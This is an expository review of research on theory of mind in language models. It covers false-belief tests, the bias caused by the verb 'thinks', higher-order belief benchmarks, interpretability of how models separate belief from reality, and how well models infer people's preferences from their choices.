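A perfect reader would always name the old place when the character missed the move and never when the character saw it, whichever verb the ending used. The 13-billion-parameter model is far from that. Its answers depend on what the character saw, but on average they depend more on the verb. With "goes", it names the old place 44 percentage points more often when the character missed the move than when the character saw it. With "thinks", the difference is 13 points. Changing "goes" to "thinks" raises the rate by 40 points when the character missed the move and by 71 when the character saw it.

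In the 32-billion-parameter model, what the character saw matters more on average than the ending. It changes the rate by 58 points with "goes" and 33 with "thinks", while switching the verb changes the rate by 15 or 40 points, depending on what the character saw. Trott and colleagues found that the effect of "thinks" was generally stronger in larger models, so we can't conclude that models gradually stop relying on the verb as they get larger. Perhaps both kinds of sensitivity grow with size. The figures in the table come from only 12 stories, so the smaller differences don't mean much.

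### Why "thinks" suggests a mistake

Suppose you know that Bo went to the store, and that Alex is aware of it. You would normally say "Alex knows that Bo went to the store." If you say "Alex thinks that Bo went to the store" instead, your listener may suspect that you aren't sure, or that Alex is wrong. Linguists call this hint an anti-presupposition. The belief could still be true, but a speaker who took it to be true would probably have chosen *know*.

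If writers follow the same habit, text will contain many sentences in which someone "thinks" something false, and a model can learn the association. It then gets false-belief passages right partly by reacting to the word *thinks*, and makes mistakes when the character knows the facts. The 13-billion-parameter OLMo 2 model treats *thinks* rather like the Mandarin verb *yǐwéi*, which means "falsely think".

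People also react to the word "thinks". Trott and colleagues reanalyzed the answers of the 613 adults who had each completed one passage, and estimated that ending the passage with "thinks" multiplied the odds that a person would name the old place by about 2.8. That put people almost exactly in the middle of the 41 models the researchers tested, whose median was about 2.9. The effect varied widely among the models and was reversed in some.

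Models match people here but not in their response to what the character saw. Trott and colleagues suggest this is because the hint in *think* is a convention, which a learner could pick up from how people use the word, whereas working out what Sean knows requires keeping track of a whole situation. That seems right to me, at least for models of this size. Competent speakers also react to "thinks", so the reaction isn't a defect in itself. The models go wrong when the hint outweighs a plain statement that Sean watched the book being moved.

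### Steering a model towards "thinks"

These results show that the ending changes a model's answers, but they don't show what happens inside the model. Kouwenhoven and colleagues investigated this with a technique called steering. Each layer of a model turns every token in a passage into a long list of numbers, called activations. The researchers took pairs of passages that differed only in their endings, recorded the activations at the last token of each, and subtracted the "goes" activations from the "thinks" ones. The result is a direction in the activations, which they call a "think vector". They could then add this vector to the model's activations, or subtract it, while the model processed another passage. To test each story, they built the vector from the other 11, so that it couldn't carry information about that story.

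They used the 7-billion-parameter instruction-tuned version of OLMo 2, which had a particularly large gap between the two endings. Steering worked best in layers 10 to 12. Adding the vector to a "goes" passage made the model more accurate about false beliefs and less accurate about true ones, as if the passage had ended with "thinks". Subtracting it from a "thinks" passage did the opposite. Contrary to this pattern, adding the vector to "thinks" passages about false beliefs lowered accuracy. The model was already almost perfect on those passages, and strengthening the effect of "thinks" may simply have disrupted it.

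The experiment is good evidence that the difference between the two endings causes the change in answers, because the passage stayed the same while the answers changed. It doesn't show that the vector represents belief, or even that the vector comes only from the verb, since the endings also differ in the words around the verb, such as "is in the" and "from the". Kouwenhoven and colleagues want to repeat the work with verbs such as *believe* and *assume*. A comparison with *know* might be more useful, because *know* also describes a state of mind but doesn't suggest that the belief is mistaken.

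### Asking about the person who moved it

Rivière and colleagues ran further tests on the 13-billion-parameter base model. In one of the original stories, David stores wine in the garage and goes out for snacks, and Marta moves the wine to the fridge. The usual question is where David will look, but Rivière and colleagues asked about Marta, who must know where the wine is because she moved it herself.

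When the passage ended with "Marta thinks the wine is in the", the model favoured the garage. The paper's estimates imply that the odds of the garage over the fridge were about nine times as high with "thinks" as with the other ending. Whether David had missed the move also changed the odds, by a factor of about two and a half, although what David saw doesn't affect what Marta knows.

These mistakes are harder to explain away than the ones about David. In the true-belief version, David watches the move, leaves and comes back, so a reader could wonder whether something changed while he was away. (Some researchers think children fail true-belief tasks for a similar reason.) Marta has just put the bottle in the fridge, so a reader has no similar reason to think she would be wrong about where it is.

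The researchers also asked who had handled the object. The model could usually say who had moved it, but it often couldn't say who had put it in its original location, and tended to name the person who moved it instead. Wording the two questions almost identically didn't help. This bias makes the model's success on "who moved it?" less impressive, since a model that always names the mover will get that question right.

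In principle, a reader needs to know that David put the wine in the garage to understand why he expects to find it there. Rivière and colleagues suggest that the model may have overlapping sensitivities rather than a single ability to track beliefs. They tested this in detail on only one model, and a base model may represent a fact but still answer certain questions about it badly. Still, we wouldn't expect this combination of errors from a model that tracked beliefs by keeping a consistent account of who did and saw what.

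### What post-training changes

van Dijk (2025), in *Theory of mind in language, minds, and machines*, reprints a 2023 study that compared 11 language models with 73 children aged seven to ten. Averaged over three kinds of test, all four base models did worse than the children, while several large instruction-tuned models did as well or better. The researchers suggested that instruction tuning works a bit like growing up among other people. Children earn approval when they take account of what a listener knows, and risk being left out when they don't. Training a model on people's ratings of its responses may reward it for something similar.

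The comparison between base and tuned models provides little evidence for this. The models differed in many other ways, and the researchers had to prompt them differently because a base model continues a text and may not answer a question. Comparing versions of the same model before and after post-training is more informative.

Kouwenhoven and colleagues found that models did worst on false-belief passages ending with "goes". Instruction tuning improved performance on these passages on average, which narrowed the gap between the "goes" and "thinks" endings. Rivière and colleagues saw a marked improvement on the same passages in the 13-billion-parameter OLMo 2 model, but its answers to the "thinks" passages barely changed, so it still got most of the true-belief ones wrong. In the 32-billion-parameter model, post-training lowered accuracy on true beliefs.

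If training had taught these models to pay attention to what another person knows, it should have helped with both kinds of belief. The gains on false beliefs came mostly from the stages that use example answers and preferences between answers, which loosely fits the cooperative idea. But those stages also teach a model to follow instructions and respond in the expected format. To test the idea properly, researchers would have to compare training on cooperative conversation with the same amount of training on something else, such as summarising documents.

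Reasoning training seemed to make models better at false-belief passages that end with "thinks" but worse at other cases, which widened the gap between the endings. However, Kouwenhoven and colleagues scored only the probability of the next word, so these models had no chance to reason before answering.

*Reasoning Promotes Robustness in Theory of Mind Tasks* (2026) examined models that did write out their reasoning and found that they handled altered versions of the tests better. Some listed the relevant facts first, or considered a character's point of view without being told to. The paper interprets this as more reliable use of abilities the models already had, rather than a new kind of social reasoning. The two results are compatible if reasoning training improves what a model can work out in several steps but not its immediate guess.

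### Altered stories, from GPT-3 to GPT-5

Much of the argument over whether models merely react to wording began with models that are now obsolete. As Jones, Trott and Bergen recount in *Comparing Humans and Large Language Models on an Experimental Protocol Inventory* (2024), Michal Kosinski reported in 2023 that accuracy on new false-belief stories had risen from 40% for an early GPT-3 to 95% for GPT-4. Tomer Ullman then showed that eight small alterations, including the transparent bag of popcorn, made a late version of GPT-3 fail. Natalie Shapira and colleagues tested 15 models on six tasks and found that none was robust.

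Ullman argued that such failures should count for more than a high average score. That makes sense when testing for a general ability, because a model that relies on a shortcut can pass many tests and still clearly fail one that the shortcut doesn't fit. But Ullman didn't test people on the altered stories, so we don't know how many they would have got wrong. We also can't learn much about current models from these failures, except how to look for shortcuts in them.

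A study in the *Proceedings of the 2nd Workshop on Advancing Artificial Intelligence* (2026) tested for a different weakness, which psychologists call the curse of knowledge. A character has a false belief about which container holds an object, and the participant estimates the probability that the character will look in each one. Participants who know where the object is may give that container too high a probability. GPT-5 gave about 100% to the container that matched the character's belief and 0% to the real location, in every condition and at all three levels of reasoning effort. GPT-4o was erratic, giving the container that matched the character's belief about 77% when the prompt revealed the real location but only 43% when it didn't, the reverse of the usual bias.

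GPT-5 came out in August 2025, so later models can presumably handle this task too. But a perfect score on a familiar kind of story is less convincing than it used to be. *Reasoning Promotes Robustness in Theory of Mind Tasks* reports that models sometimes write that a problem "is a classic example of a false belief test". Recognising the test needn't stop a model from thinking about the character, any more than it would stop a psychology student. But the model may give the standard answer even when someone has changed the story to make that answer wrong. In an October 2026 survey, van Duijn and colleagues still describe the success of the most capable models as brittle under simple changes to the format.

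### Beliefs about beliefs

Harder tests cover what one person believes about another person's beliefs. "Where does Amy think the cake is?" is a first-order question, and "Where does Amy think Ben thinks the cake is?" is second-order. In a 2026 paper, Winnie Street and colleagues claimed that language models perform at the level of adult humans on higher-order tasks.

*Beyond Belief Nesting* (You, Wang and colleagues, 2026) argues that the wording of a question can make it look harder than it is. Suppose Amy and Ben watch each other watch the cake go into the fridge. Amy thinks the cake is in the fridge, and she thinks Ben thinks so too. Both beliefs follow from one event, and adding Carol and Dan to the group would make a question about these beliefs longer but no harder. Now suppose Ben leaves and Amy moves the cake to the oven. Amy thinks the cake is in the oven, but she thinks Ben thinks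 it is in the fridge. A reader has to keep two events separate to get both beliefs right.

You et al. call the number of separate events a question depends on its effective order. They found that, in several existing tests, most of the supposedly difficult questions had a low effective order. In Hi-ToM, a widely used test, only three of the 120 fourth-order questions depended on four separate events. For 85% of the 120, a model could get the right answer by answering a simpler question or saying where the object really was.

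Street and colleagues' test has a similar problem. It has 70 statements about mental states, at five levels of difficulty, and none of the statements in the top three levels had as high an effective order as its wording suggested. Often the story simply stated what one character thought about another's thoughts. The analysis by You and colleagues used a language model to label the events in this test, so the exact figures are less certain. The models may well have matched adults on the test, but that doesn't show that either group was reasoning through four or five layers of belief.

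You and colleagues then built their own test, with 1,000 questions whose effective order matched their wording. The models had to produce an answer themselves and couldn't choose from a list. Here are the percentages they got right when answering immediately:

| Model | 1st order | 2nd | 3rd | 4th | 5th |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Sol | 92.0 | 62.0 | 58.5 | 32.5 | 36.0 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 69.5 | 33.0 | 42.5 | 16.0 | 21.5 |
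| Gemini 3 Flash | 72.5 | 34.5 | 41.0 | 17.0 | 16.0 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 60.0 | 49.0 | 32.5 | 14.5 | 14.0 |

Two of the models did slightly better on fifth-order questions than on fourth-order ones, but this may be because of how the test was designed. The right answer to a fifth-order question tends to be one of the first places the story mentions, so a model could find it without tracking what the characters believe.

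These scores are low, but they mostly reflect what the models do without reasoning first. With extended reasoning, average accuracy rose to 60.5% at fourth order and 57.9% at fifth. When the models were simply asked to reason step by step on the prose versions of the stories, they averaged 90% at first order but only 62% at second. The second-order result is more worrying than the higher-order ones, because people seldom need to know what Amy thinks Ben thinks Carol thinks, but planning a surprise party takes at least two levels.

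Accuracy improved further when the models only had to record who saw each event and who knew about it, and an ordinary program worked out the answer from that record. With extended reasoning, this raised the averages to 83.2% at fourth order and 85.8% at fifth. GPT-6 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5 did almost as well when they applied the program's rules themselves. Much of their difficulty therefore seems to come from keeping the evidence organised rather than from an inability to understand that beliefs can be nested.

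The best models of late 2026 weren't among the four tested, so this evidence doesn't settle what they can do. But it shows that we can't assume the OLMo 2 results apply to recent models. Recent models that reason step by step usually answer first-order questions correctly, even in complicated stories that leave no easy shortcut.

### Playing against an opponent

Another way to reduce the influence of wording is to use games instead of stories. In *Assessing mentalization in humans and large language models*, Sohail, Zhong and colleagues (2026) had people and models play two repeated games in which they could do better by predicting an opponent. In the inspection game, an employee decides whether to work or shirk while an employer decides whether to inspect. The employer was a program that took account of what the player was likely to expect. The other game was rock-paper-scissors against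 programs of three levels of sophistication, with letters replacing the usual names so that models couldn't rely on habits learned from text.

GPT-5 earned about as much as people in the inspection game. In rock-paper-scissors, it adapted to the more sophisticated opponents and did better than people. When the researchers asked three older models to predict the employer's choice before making their own, all three earned more.

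Higher earnings don't necessarily mean better mind reading. When the models made predictions first, Gemini 2.0 Flash's average payoff rose from 14.2 to 22.4 although its predictions were worse than chance, and DeepSeek's rose from 18.0 to 25.1 with predictions no better than chance. Across the groups, players who switched more often between working and shirking tended to earn more. A model can earn more by becoming less predictable, without understanding its opponent any better. Sohail and colleagues therefore also compared the sequences of choices with mathematical models of different strategies, which is more informative than comparing scores.

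### Looking inside the models

Behaviour alone may not show whether a model keeps a character's belief separate from the facts. Researchers can look for this separation inside the model by training a probe, a simple classifier, to extract information from the model's activations. Zhu and colleagues did this in 2024 with two 7-billion-parameter models. According to van Duijn and colleagues, the probes could separately extract what the main character believed and what the all-knowing reader knew.

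A probe shows that the information is there, but not that the model uses it. Researchers can test whether it does by changing part of the model and seeing whether its answers change. *Belief-reality separation lives in routing over a shared value slot* (Steele, Wen and Han, 2026) describes two earlier results of this kind. Yuheng Wu and colleagues found that disturbing certain small sets of parameters makes a model worse at theory-of-mind tasks. Nikhil Prakash and colleagues identified a process they call a lookback, in which the model answers a question about a character's belief by going back to information about what the character saw and retrieving the answer from there. This is closer to what we would want from a system that tracks beliefs than following a rule such as "*thinks* means the old place".

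Steele and colleagues gave a model very short texts, such as "Anna believes the cup is blue. In reality the cup is red." The model then completed a sentence about what Anna thinks or about what is true. The researchers copied small parts of the model's activations from one text into another to see which ones controlled the answer.

The researchers found two parts of the model involved. One holds the colour, and copying it from another text changes the answers about Anna's belief and about reality almost equally. The other acts where the question appears and determines whether the model reports the colour Anna believes the cup to be or its real colour. When the researchers copied in this second part from a text about a different object of a different colour, the model switched from the cup's real colour to the one Anna believed it was, or the reverse, in every case, and never gave the other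 object's colour. When they removed the part that selects Anna's belief from a 7-billion-parameter OLMo 2 model, its accuracy about her belief fell from 96% to zero.

The mechanism doesn't seem to depend on one verb. In the one model tested for this, the part identified using *believes* also worked with *reckons* and *is convinced*. In another test, Anna paints a cup blue, Ben paints it red, and Carol sees only one of them paint. Changing which painter Carol saw changed the model's answer about her belief roughly 99% of the time.

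Models of about this size have such a mechanism but still make many mistakes with "thinks", perhaps because they keep a place for the character's belief and sometimes put the wrong thing in it. Steele and colleagues' sentences state who saw what in a few words, whereas the longer stories give the model more to keep track of and more familiar patterns to fall back on. This explanation is a guess, since nobody has yet traced the "think" effect through this mechanism.

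It is also unclear how much the mechanism has to do with minds. In a companion paper, Steele and colleagues report that models use the same mechanism for fiction, hypothetical situations and the past. It may be a general way to separate what is true according to someone or something from what is actually true. That would fit the complement-clause hypothesis quite well, because de Villiers thinks these clauses give children a format for doing this. But the Nicaraguan homesigners could say what an outdated photograph showed and still did badly on false beliefs, so at least in people, the first ability can exist without the second. Steele and colleagues also didn't test whether a model uses Anna's belief to predict what she will do.

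### People take shortcuts too

One reply to the evidence that models use shortcuts is that people use them too. You et al. ran a small pilot with human participants, who couldn't reread the stories while answering. On fourth-order questions, participants got 41.7% right when a shortcut was available and 6.7% when one wasn't. If we took reliance on shortcuts as proof that language models have no theory of mind, we would have to say the same about the participants.

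*Does reading words help you to read minds?* (Jones, Trott and Bergen, 2024) seems at first to contradict this. In the study, 117 students answered questions about stories with up to seven layers of belief. They did better than chance at every level, with an overall accuracy of 85% when they chose between two answers and 81% when they judged a single statement. The researchers suspected that students might compare the two answers to avoid working through the whole chain, or pick up the answers from earlier questions, but found little sign of either.

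But they didn't check whether a single event could settle several layers at once, the shortcut that worries You and colleagues. The students may therefore have followed the stories well without keeping seven layers apart. The pilot also used only three stories, and the ban on rereading probably made it partly a test of memory. A fairer comparison would let people refer back to the text, as the models can.

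The reply is a good argument against double standards, because a test that most people fail can't show that models lack something people have. But it doesn't excuse every mistake. Although Rivière and colleagues didn't ask people where Marta thinks the wine is, it's hard to imagine many adults answering "the garage."

Hu, Sosa and Ullman distinguish between giving the same answers as people and computing them in the same way, a distinction that applies to almost every result here. GPT-5 gives the same answers as people on simple false-belief stories. Studies of activations examine how models compute their answers, but we don't understand how people compute theirs well enough to say whether the two match.

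There is also some doubt about the tests themselves. Kouwenhoven and colleagues note that people tend to get similar scores when they retake false-belief tests, and that the scores correlate with social skills such as detecting lies. Jones and colleagues, who compared people and models, are more pessimistic. They point out that people who do well on one theory-of-mind test don't necessarily do well on another, and that scores don't consistently predict how people get on socially.

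They therefore gave GPT-3 six different tests. It matched people on several but made systematic errors on others, particularly when it had to use what a speaker knew to work out what the speaker meant. For example, "It's cold in here" may be a request to turn on the heater, but probably not if the speaker knows the heater is broken. GPT-3 is old, and newer models may find this easy. Even so, a model could answer every question about Sean's book correctly and still misunderstand what the person in the cold room wants.

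## How well language models infer what people want

To understand a remark such as "It's cold in here", a listener has to infer what the speaker wants and believes. An AI assistant has a similar problem when it has to suggest a flight based on the ones a customer booked before.

### Working backwards from an action

*Theories of Mind as Domain-Specific Languages of Thought* (Chandra, Ragan-Kelley and colleagues, 2026) describes the standard mathematical version of this reasoning, which treats beliefs and desires as joint causes of an action. An observer who knows how these causes work can predict the action from them or infer them from the action. Early versions of the method inferred only a person's goal. According to *Structured Machine Theory of Mind from Agent Trajectories* (2026), Baker and colleagues extended it in 2017 to infer what a person wants, believes and perceives simultaneously.

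The backward step uses Bayes' rule:

P(desire, belief | action) ∝ P(action | desire, belief) × P(desire, belief)

The left side is the probability that someone has a particular desire and belief, given what they did. The first term on the right is how likely they would be to do it if they had that desire and belief. The last term is how likely that combination was before they did anything. The symbol ∝ means "is proportional to", so we calculate the right side for every combination and then scale the results to add up to 100%.

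Suppose the blue cupboard holds chocolate and the green one holds crackers. While Maxi is outside, his mother swaps the two foods. Maxi comes in and opens the blue cupboard, which now contains crackers. Assume there was a 70% chance that he wanted chocolate and a 30% chance that he wanted crackers. Whichever he wanted, there was a 90% chance that he didn't know about the swap. He opens the cupboard where he expects to find what he wants 95% of the time.

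| Maxi wants | Knows about the swap? | Probability beforehand | Chance of opening blue | Product | Probability afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chocolate | No | 63% | 95% | 59.85% | 93% |
| Chocolate | Yes | 7% | 5% | 0.35% | 1% |
| Crackers | No | 27% | 5% | 1.35% | 2% |
| Crackers | Yes | 3% | 95% | 2.85% | 4% |

Maxi almost certainly wants chocolate. But an observer who assumes he knows what is in the cupboards will consider only the two "yes" rows. In those rows, crackers outweigh chocolate by 2.85 to 0.35, so the observer will be 89% sure that Maxi wants crackers. If the same thing happens another afternoon, the observer will be 99% sure. This is why Evans and colleagues warned that more data doesn't fix a systematic mistake.

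(Preschoolers do something like this calculation when they infer which toys a puppet likes, but the puppet can see what it is picking up, so they can leave out the beliefs.)

### Telling goals from mistakes

The calculation assumed that Maxi usually looks where he expects to find what he wants. *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017) showed that without any assumption of this kind, an observer can't work out what a person wants, even with perfect knowledge of what the person would do in every situation.

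They describe a person as a combination of a reward function, which scores how good each outcome is for that person, and a planner, which covers everything that turns those scores into actions, including biases, forgetfulness and false beliefs. The observer sees only the actions. For any behaviour and any reward function, there is some planner that leads from one to the other. So all of these explanations fit everything that Maxi will ever do:

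- He is perfectly rational, and all he wants is to do exactly what he does.
- He doesn't want anything, and just happens to behave this way.
- He always does whatever is worst by his own standards, and hates all of it.

Preferring the simplest explanation doesn't help us pick out the sensible one. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces an explanation. The program for each absurd explanation has to reproduce Maxi's behaviour and add a line or two. The program for the sensible explanation has to reproduce the same behaviour and also record which of his actions were mistakes and how bad they were, so it is probably longer.

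Even if we found the sensible explanation, an opposite one would fit the same behavior. Suppose Maxi likes chocolate and is fairly good at getting what he likes. We could equally say that he hates chocolate and is fairly good at getting what he hates. The two descriptions differ by two minus signs, which add almost nothing to the length of the program, so we can't use simplicity to tell whether Maxi loves or hates chocolate.

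Armstrong and Mindermann proved that the absurd explanations are among the simplest, and that the reversed one is about as simple as the original, provided the programming language is reasonable. They also argue at length that the sensible explanation is more complicated, but this is only a conjecture.

They also give a more believable example, in which Alice is playing poker against Bob. She has a full house, which only four tens would beat, and Bob has been betting very confidently. Alice calls. Perhaps she wants the money and has calculated that four tens are unlikely. Or perhaps she is attracted to Bob, has concluded from his confidence that he does have four tens, and is letting him win to flatter him. She would make the same move whether she was trying to win or to lose. We could watch what she does when she knows Bob's cards, but we would then be relying on assumptions about how people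 normally behave.

Armstrong and Mindermann use the term "normative assumptions" for assumptions about what people are likely to want and what counts as behaving reasonably. Observation alone can't supply these assumptions. People often agree about who has made a mistake, so they must share some of them.

### Whether text can supply the assumptions

People often write about their mistakes. Someone who writes "I bought it on impulse and never used it" is indicating that the purchase is poor evidence of what they want. Novels, advice columns and product reviews are full of such remarks, along with people's reasons for what they did and their opinions of what others did. A model that learns to predict this text should learn a good deal about how people distinguish goals from errors.

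This doesn't strictly get around the theorem, because writing is also behaviour. An observer could explain a regretful review by supposing that the writer likes the product and also likes writing regretful reviews. To treat the review as evidence about the purchase, we have to assume that people usually mean what they write about their regrets. But that assumption is much smaller and safer than a complete theory of human error, so text seems to help a lot in practice.

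Armstrong and Mindermann give reasons not to rely entirely on people's own assessments. People are partly blind to their own biases, and their reports of their values can change with the order of the questions. Judgements about other people vary too. In a 1984 study by Joan Miller, Americans and Indians explained the same behaviour in systematically different ways.

Models may also learn to see people as more rational than they are. *LLM Agents Are Hypersensitive to Nudges* (2025) cites a 2024 finding by Liu and colleagues that language models treat people as highly rational decision-makers. Perhaps this is because people tend to make their choices sound sensible when they explain them in writing. Such a model would be prone to the same error as the observer who thinks that Maxi wants crackers. The finding predates current models, which may have improved.

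### Recommending flights

*Bayesian Teaching Enables Probabilistic Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Qiu, Sha and colleagues, 2025) tested whether models can infer preferences from choices. A simulated user chooses among three flights that differ in departure time, duration, number of stops and price. For each feature, the user may have a strong or weak preference for high or low values, or no preference, which gives 624 possible users. In each of five rounds, the model sees three new flights, recommends one, and then learns which one the user wanted.

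The researchers compared the models with a program that applies Bayes' rule exactly. It starts by treating all 624 users as equally likely. If the user picks a four-hour nonstop flight for $750 over a ten-hour flight with two stops for $100, the program rules out the possibility that the user only cares about saving money. It then recommends the flight that looks best given the remaining possibilities.

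After each round, the researchers tested the models on 100 new sets of flights. Guessing would give 33%.

| | After one round | After five rounds |
|---|---|---|
| Exact Bayesian program | 58% | 81% |
| Llama 3 (70 billion parameters) | 45% | 58% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 45% | 51% |
| People | 39% | 47% |
| GPT-4.1 Mini | 40% | 42% |
| Gemma 2 (9 billion parameters) | 37% | 37% |

Most of the models learned little after the first round, and some learned nothing. Asking them to reason step by step didn't help much, and neither did giving them 30 rounds instead of five. Base models did no better, so for models of this generation, text training alone wasn't enough.

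People can infer each other's preferences, but even they got fewer than half of the recommendations right. (They saw only 48 of the 624 users, so the comparison with the models is approximate.) Some of the difficulty probably comes from keeping track of four features over several rounds rather than from inferring preferences. In another respect, the task is simpler than real life. The model never has to consider that the user might have false beliefs or make mistakes, because the user sees every flight's details and always picks the one that suits them best.

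### Learning from educated guesses

Qiu and colleagues then trained three of the smaller models on examples of good recommendations. One version of each model learned from an assistant that always knew the right answer. Another learned from the Bayesian program, which often guessed wrong in the early rounds. The researchers call this second method Bayesian teaching. Here are the results after five rounds for the Gemma model, including two tasks that it had not trained on:

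| Task | No extra training | Trained on right answers | Trained on Bayesian guesses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flights | 37% | 61% | 76% |
| Hotels | 37% | 53% | 66% |
| Online shopping | 54% | 61% | 73% |

The Bayesian program makes mistakes, but it works better as a teacher than one that is always right. In the first round nobody could know what the user wants, so a right answer then teaches the model nothing about how to reason. The Bayesian program's guess is always the one that the evidence so far supports, so the model can learn to reproduce it.

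The shopping result is the most impressive because the task used descriptions of real products and the researchers had no exact formula for solving it. All three models improved on this task, although Qwen did about equally well with either kind of training. Training directly on shopping examples worked even better.

A model might have learned to make the right sort of recommendation without inferring anything about the user. In *Bayesian Fine-tuning Yields Language Models that are as Bayesian as their Beliefs Allow*, Tsvilodub, Waldis and colleagues (2026) tested this by using probes to read what the trained Gemma models' activations implied about the user's preferences. When they changed the Bayesian-taught model's activations to represent a different preference, its recommendation correctly changed or stayed the same 77% of the time, compared with 52% for the model trained on right answers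 and 50% by chance. So Bayesian teaching does seem to have produced some real preference inference.

The training was ordinary next-word prediction on text that the researchers had constructed. This suggests that the original models struggled because of what was in their training text, not because prediction can't teach this kind of reasoning. Ordinary text seldom lists one person's choices in order, with a careful reasoner's best guess after each. *Learning What to Ask and What to Believe* (2026) extends the method to models that also choose their questions. In one of its tasks, a teacher program estimates how much a person values each of eight film features and asks the question it expects to be most informative.

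Qiu and colleagues trained only small models and left open whether larger models, or ones that reason in words, would benefit as much.

### What most people want

A developer might want a model to know what people in general value, what a particular person wants now, or what that person would want if better informed. A model can infer one of these well and another poorly, as Qiu and colleagues found when they replaced simulated users with 500 real people.

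The simulated users had been as likely to love as to hate expensive flights with lots of stops, whereas most real people prefer cheap flights. When the researchers limited the simulated users to preferences that real people had reported, the models without extra training, which had done little better than guessing, did well from the start. The original Gemma model scored about 60% instead of 37%. But these models still didn't improve as they saw more of a person's choices. A model can guess that a customer prefers cheap flights without knowing anything about that customer. Google Research's *Teaching LLMs to reason like Bayesians* describes it as a typical shortcut to assume that everyone wants the cheapest option.

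*Agentic-Priors* (2026) found a similar pattern in several datasets of people's choices about things such as cars and beer. A language model's general knowledge of people improved predictions about a person whose choices it hadn't seen. This advantage shrank quickly once some of the person's choices were known, and in three datasets a single choice eliminated the gain in accuracy. Statistical models that had learned from many other people's choices still made better predictions.

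Text should help most with this kind of general knowledge, and models handle it well. *Do LLMs Choose Like Humans?* (2026) notes that models have become better at predicting human behaviour in general, but warns that a model can match people's choices without arriving at them in the same way.

### What one person wants

In *Should I State or Should I Show?*, Ellis and Huang (2026) tested a stronger model on real individuals. They had 267 Americans make 13 choices, each between two lotteries, such as a safe one with a modest prize and a risky one with a bigger prize. Participants then wrote instructions for an AI that would choose for them, and afterward made 13 new choices themselves. Their bonus could depend on the AI's choices, so they had a reason to write good instructions.

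Claude Opus 4.5 then tried to predict the new choices. Guessing would get half of them right.

| What the predictor knew | New choices predicted |
|---|---|
| Claude, nothing about the person | 65% |
| Claude, the person's written instructions | 71% |
| Claude, the person's 13 earlier choices | 74% |
| Standard economic model, the same 13 choices | 75% |

Given the earlier choices, Claude did as well as a model that economists designed for this purpose. Two well-selected choices were enough to match the written instructions. GPT-5.4 gave similar results.

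This is much better than the flight results, but knowing about the individual added only nine points to what Claude could predict about anybody. Accuracy may be limited partly because some people choose inconsistently, which makes them hard for anyone to predict. Lotteries are also a favourable case, because they involve only prizes and probabilities, and economists have been writing about such choices for decades.

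Inferring a preference from months of conversation is harder, especially if the preference changes. *HorizonBench* (Li, Paranjape and colleagues, 2026) tests this using six-month conversation histories that language models generated for 360 simulated users. One user enjoys philosophical discussion in the style of Socrates, then becomes a chief executive and starts to prefer direct advice, without saying so. Later she asks whether it is better to be respected or liked, and the model being tested has to choose which of five replies suits her best. When a preference has changed, one of the wrong replies usually fits the old preference.

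The best of 25 models, Claude Opus 4.5, got 52.8% of the questions right, and ten models did worse than the 20% expected from guessing. The scores are low partly because the researchers kept only questions that five models, some of them among the 25, had all got wrong without seeing the history. This removes users whose preferences are easy to guess, so a model that falls back on what people usually want will do worse than chance.

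The test is therefore useful for isolating what a model has learned about the individual. It provides less evidence for the paper's main claim, that models fail to update when preferences change. All 25 models did worse on changed preferences than on unchanged ones, but the average gap was only 2.7 points. When they were wrong about a changed preference, they chose the outdated reply 29% of the time, compared with the 25% we'd expect if they didn't favour it, so most of the errors must have some other cause.

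The researchers also tested two newer models on 200 questions about changed preferences:

| What the model saw | GPT-6 Astra | Gemini 4 Argon |
|---|---|---|
| The full six months | 28.5% | 63.5% |
| Only the relevant conversations | 27% | 58% |
| The same, plus a sentence stating the change | 49% | 69% |

Removing everything except the right conversations didn't help, so finding them doesn't seem to be the problem. Telling the models what had changed did help, so both had missed something they could have inferred. But GPT-6 Astra still got half the questions wrong after roughly being told the answer, so the test must measure something besides inference, such as how well a model matches a preference to a reply.

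People can usually make the inference. Three annotators read the user's earlier preference and what the user had said about the life event, and the majority picked the right new preference for 87% of 60 questions. Their task was easier than the models' because they chose between short descriptions rather than complete replies.

The models' tendency not to update would also be sensible in real life. Li and colleagues followed 160 people for 13 weeks and found that only 17.5% of the events these people had planned were followed by large changes in several related preferences. In the benchmark, 59% of the questions involve a changed preference. However, a good observer would have noticed that most of the simulated users expressed their new preference more often than their old one, and this difference in frequency didn't make the models more accurate.

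Several other studies from 2026 suggest that models make poor use of what they know about an individual:

- *BayesBench* (2026) gave models a person's film ratings with the titles removed, so that they couldn't rely on what they knew about the films. Larger models got better at identifying what type of viewer the person was as ratings accumulated, but didn't reliably use this to predict new ratings.
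- *APeB* (2026) tested whether models could pick out what someone had chosen, given the person's history with products and media. GPT-5.2 was right about 25% of the time on a set of hard cases, and increasing the history from 60 records to 240 didn't improve performance.
- In *ComPASS* (2026), which tested emotional support, seeing past interactions raised the scores of GPT-5.1, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.5 by only 0.11 to 0.16 points, from starting scores of between 2.4 and 2.8.
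- *Statistical Priors for Implicit Preferences* (2026) found that a simple statistical learner recovered simulated users' preferences better than language models with a memory did.

Models can infer what one person wants if the evidence is compact and the options are simple, and the better models do this about as well as a purpose-built formula. Models are much less reliable when they have to extract a preference that differs from most people's from a long history.

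### What someone would want if better informed

It is sometimes easy to work out what someone would want if their beliefs were correct. If we know that Maxi wants chocolate and missed the swap, we can keep the desire, correct the belief, and conclude that he would want to open the green cupboard. A model that can infer both the belief and the desire should be able to do this too.

Inferring what someone wants is harder when new information would change the desire itself, as with de Font-Reaulx's smoker, who values smoking only because of a false belief that it is nearly harmless. None of the experiments above tests this. In them, a prediction counts as correct if it matches what the person chose or, for simulated users, what the researchers decided the person prefers. A model that correctly predicted what someone would choose after thinking it over could therefore be marked wrong.

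The lottery experiment included pairs of related choices. For example, the first choice might be between $30 for certain and an 80% chance of $40, and the second between a 25% chance of $30 and a 20% chance of $40. The second choice is the same as the first with every chance cut to a quarter, so according to the standard theory of rational choice, anyone who takes the safer option in the first should also take it in the second. Many people instead take the safer option in the first and the riskier one in the second. Ellis and Huang found that the more often participants reversed themselves on questions of this type, the harder they were to predict.

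Should an AI that chooses for such a person copy the reversal or correct it? In a 1974 study that Armstrong and Mindermann describe, Paul Slovic and Amos Tversky found that people disagreed about which answers to a similar puzzle were rational, and that some changed their minds after hearing an argument. What these people would want "if better informed" may therefore depend on who informs them.

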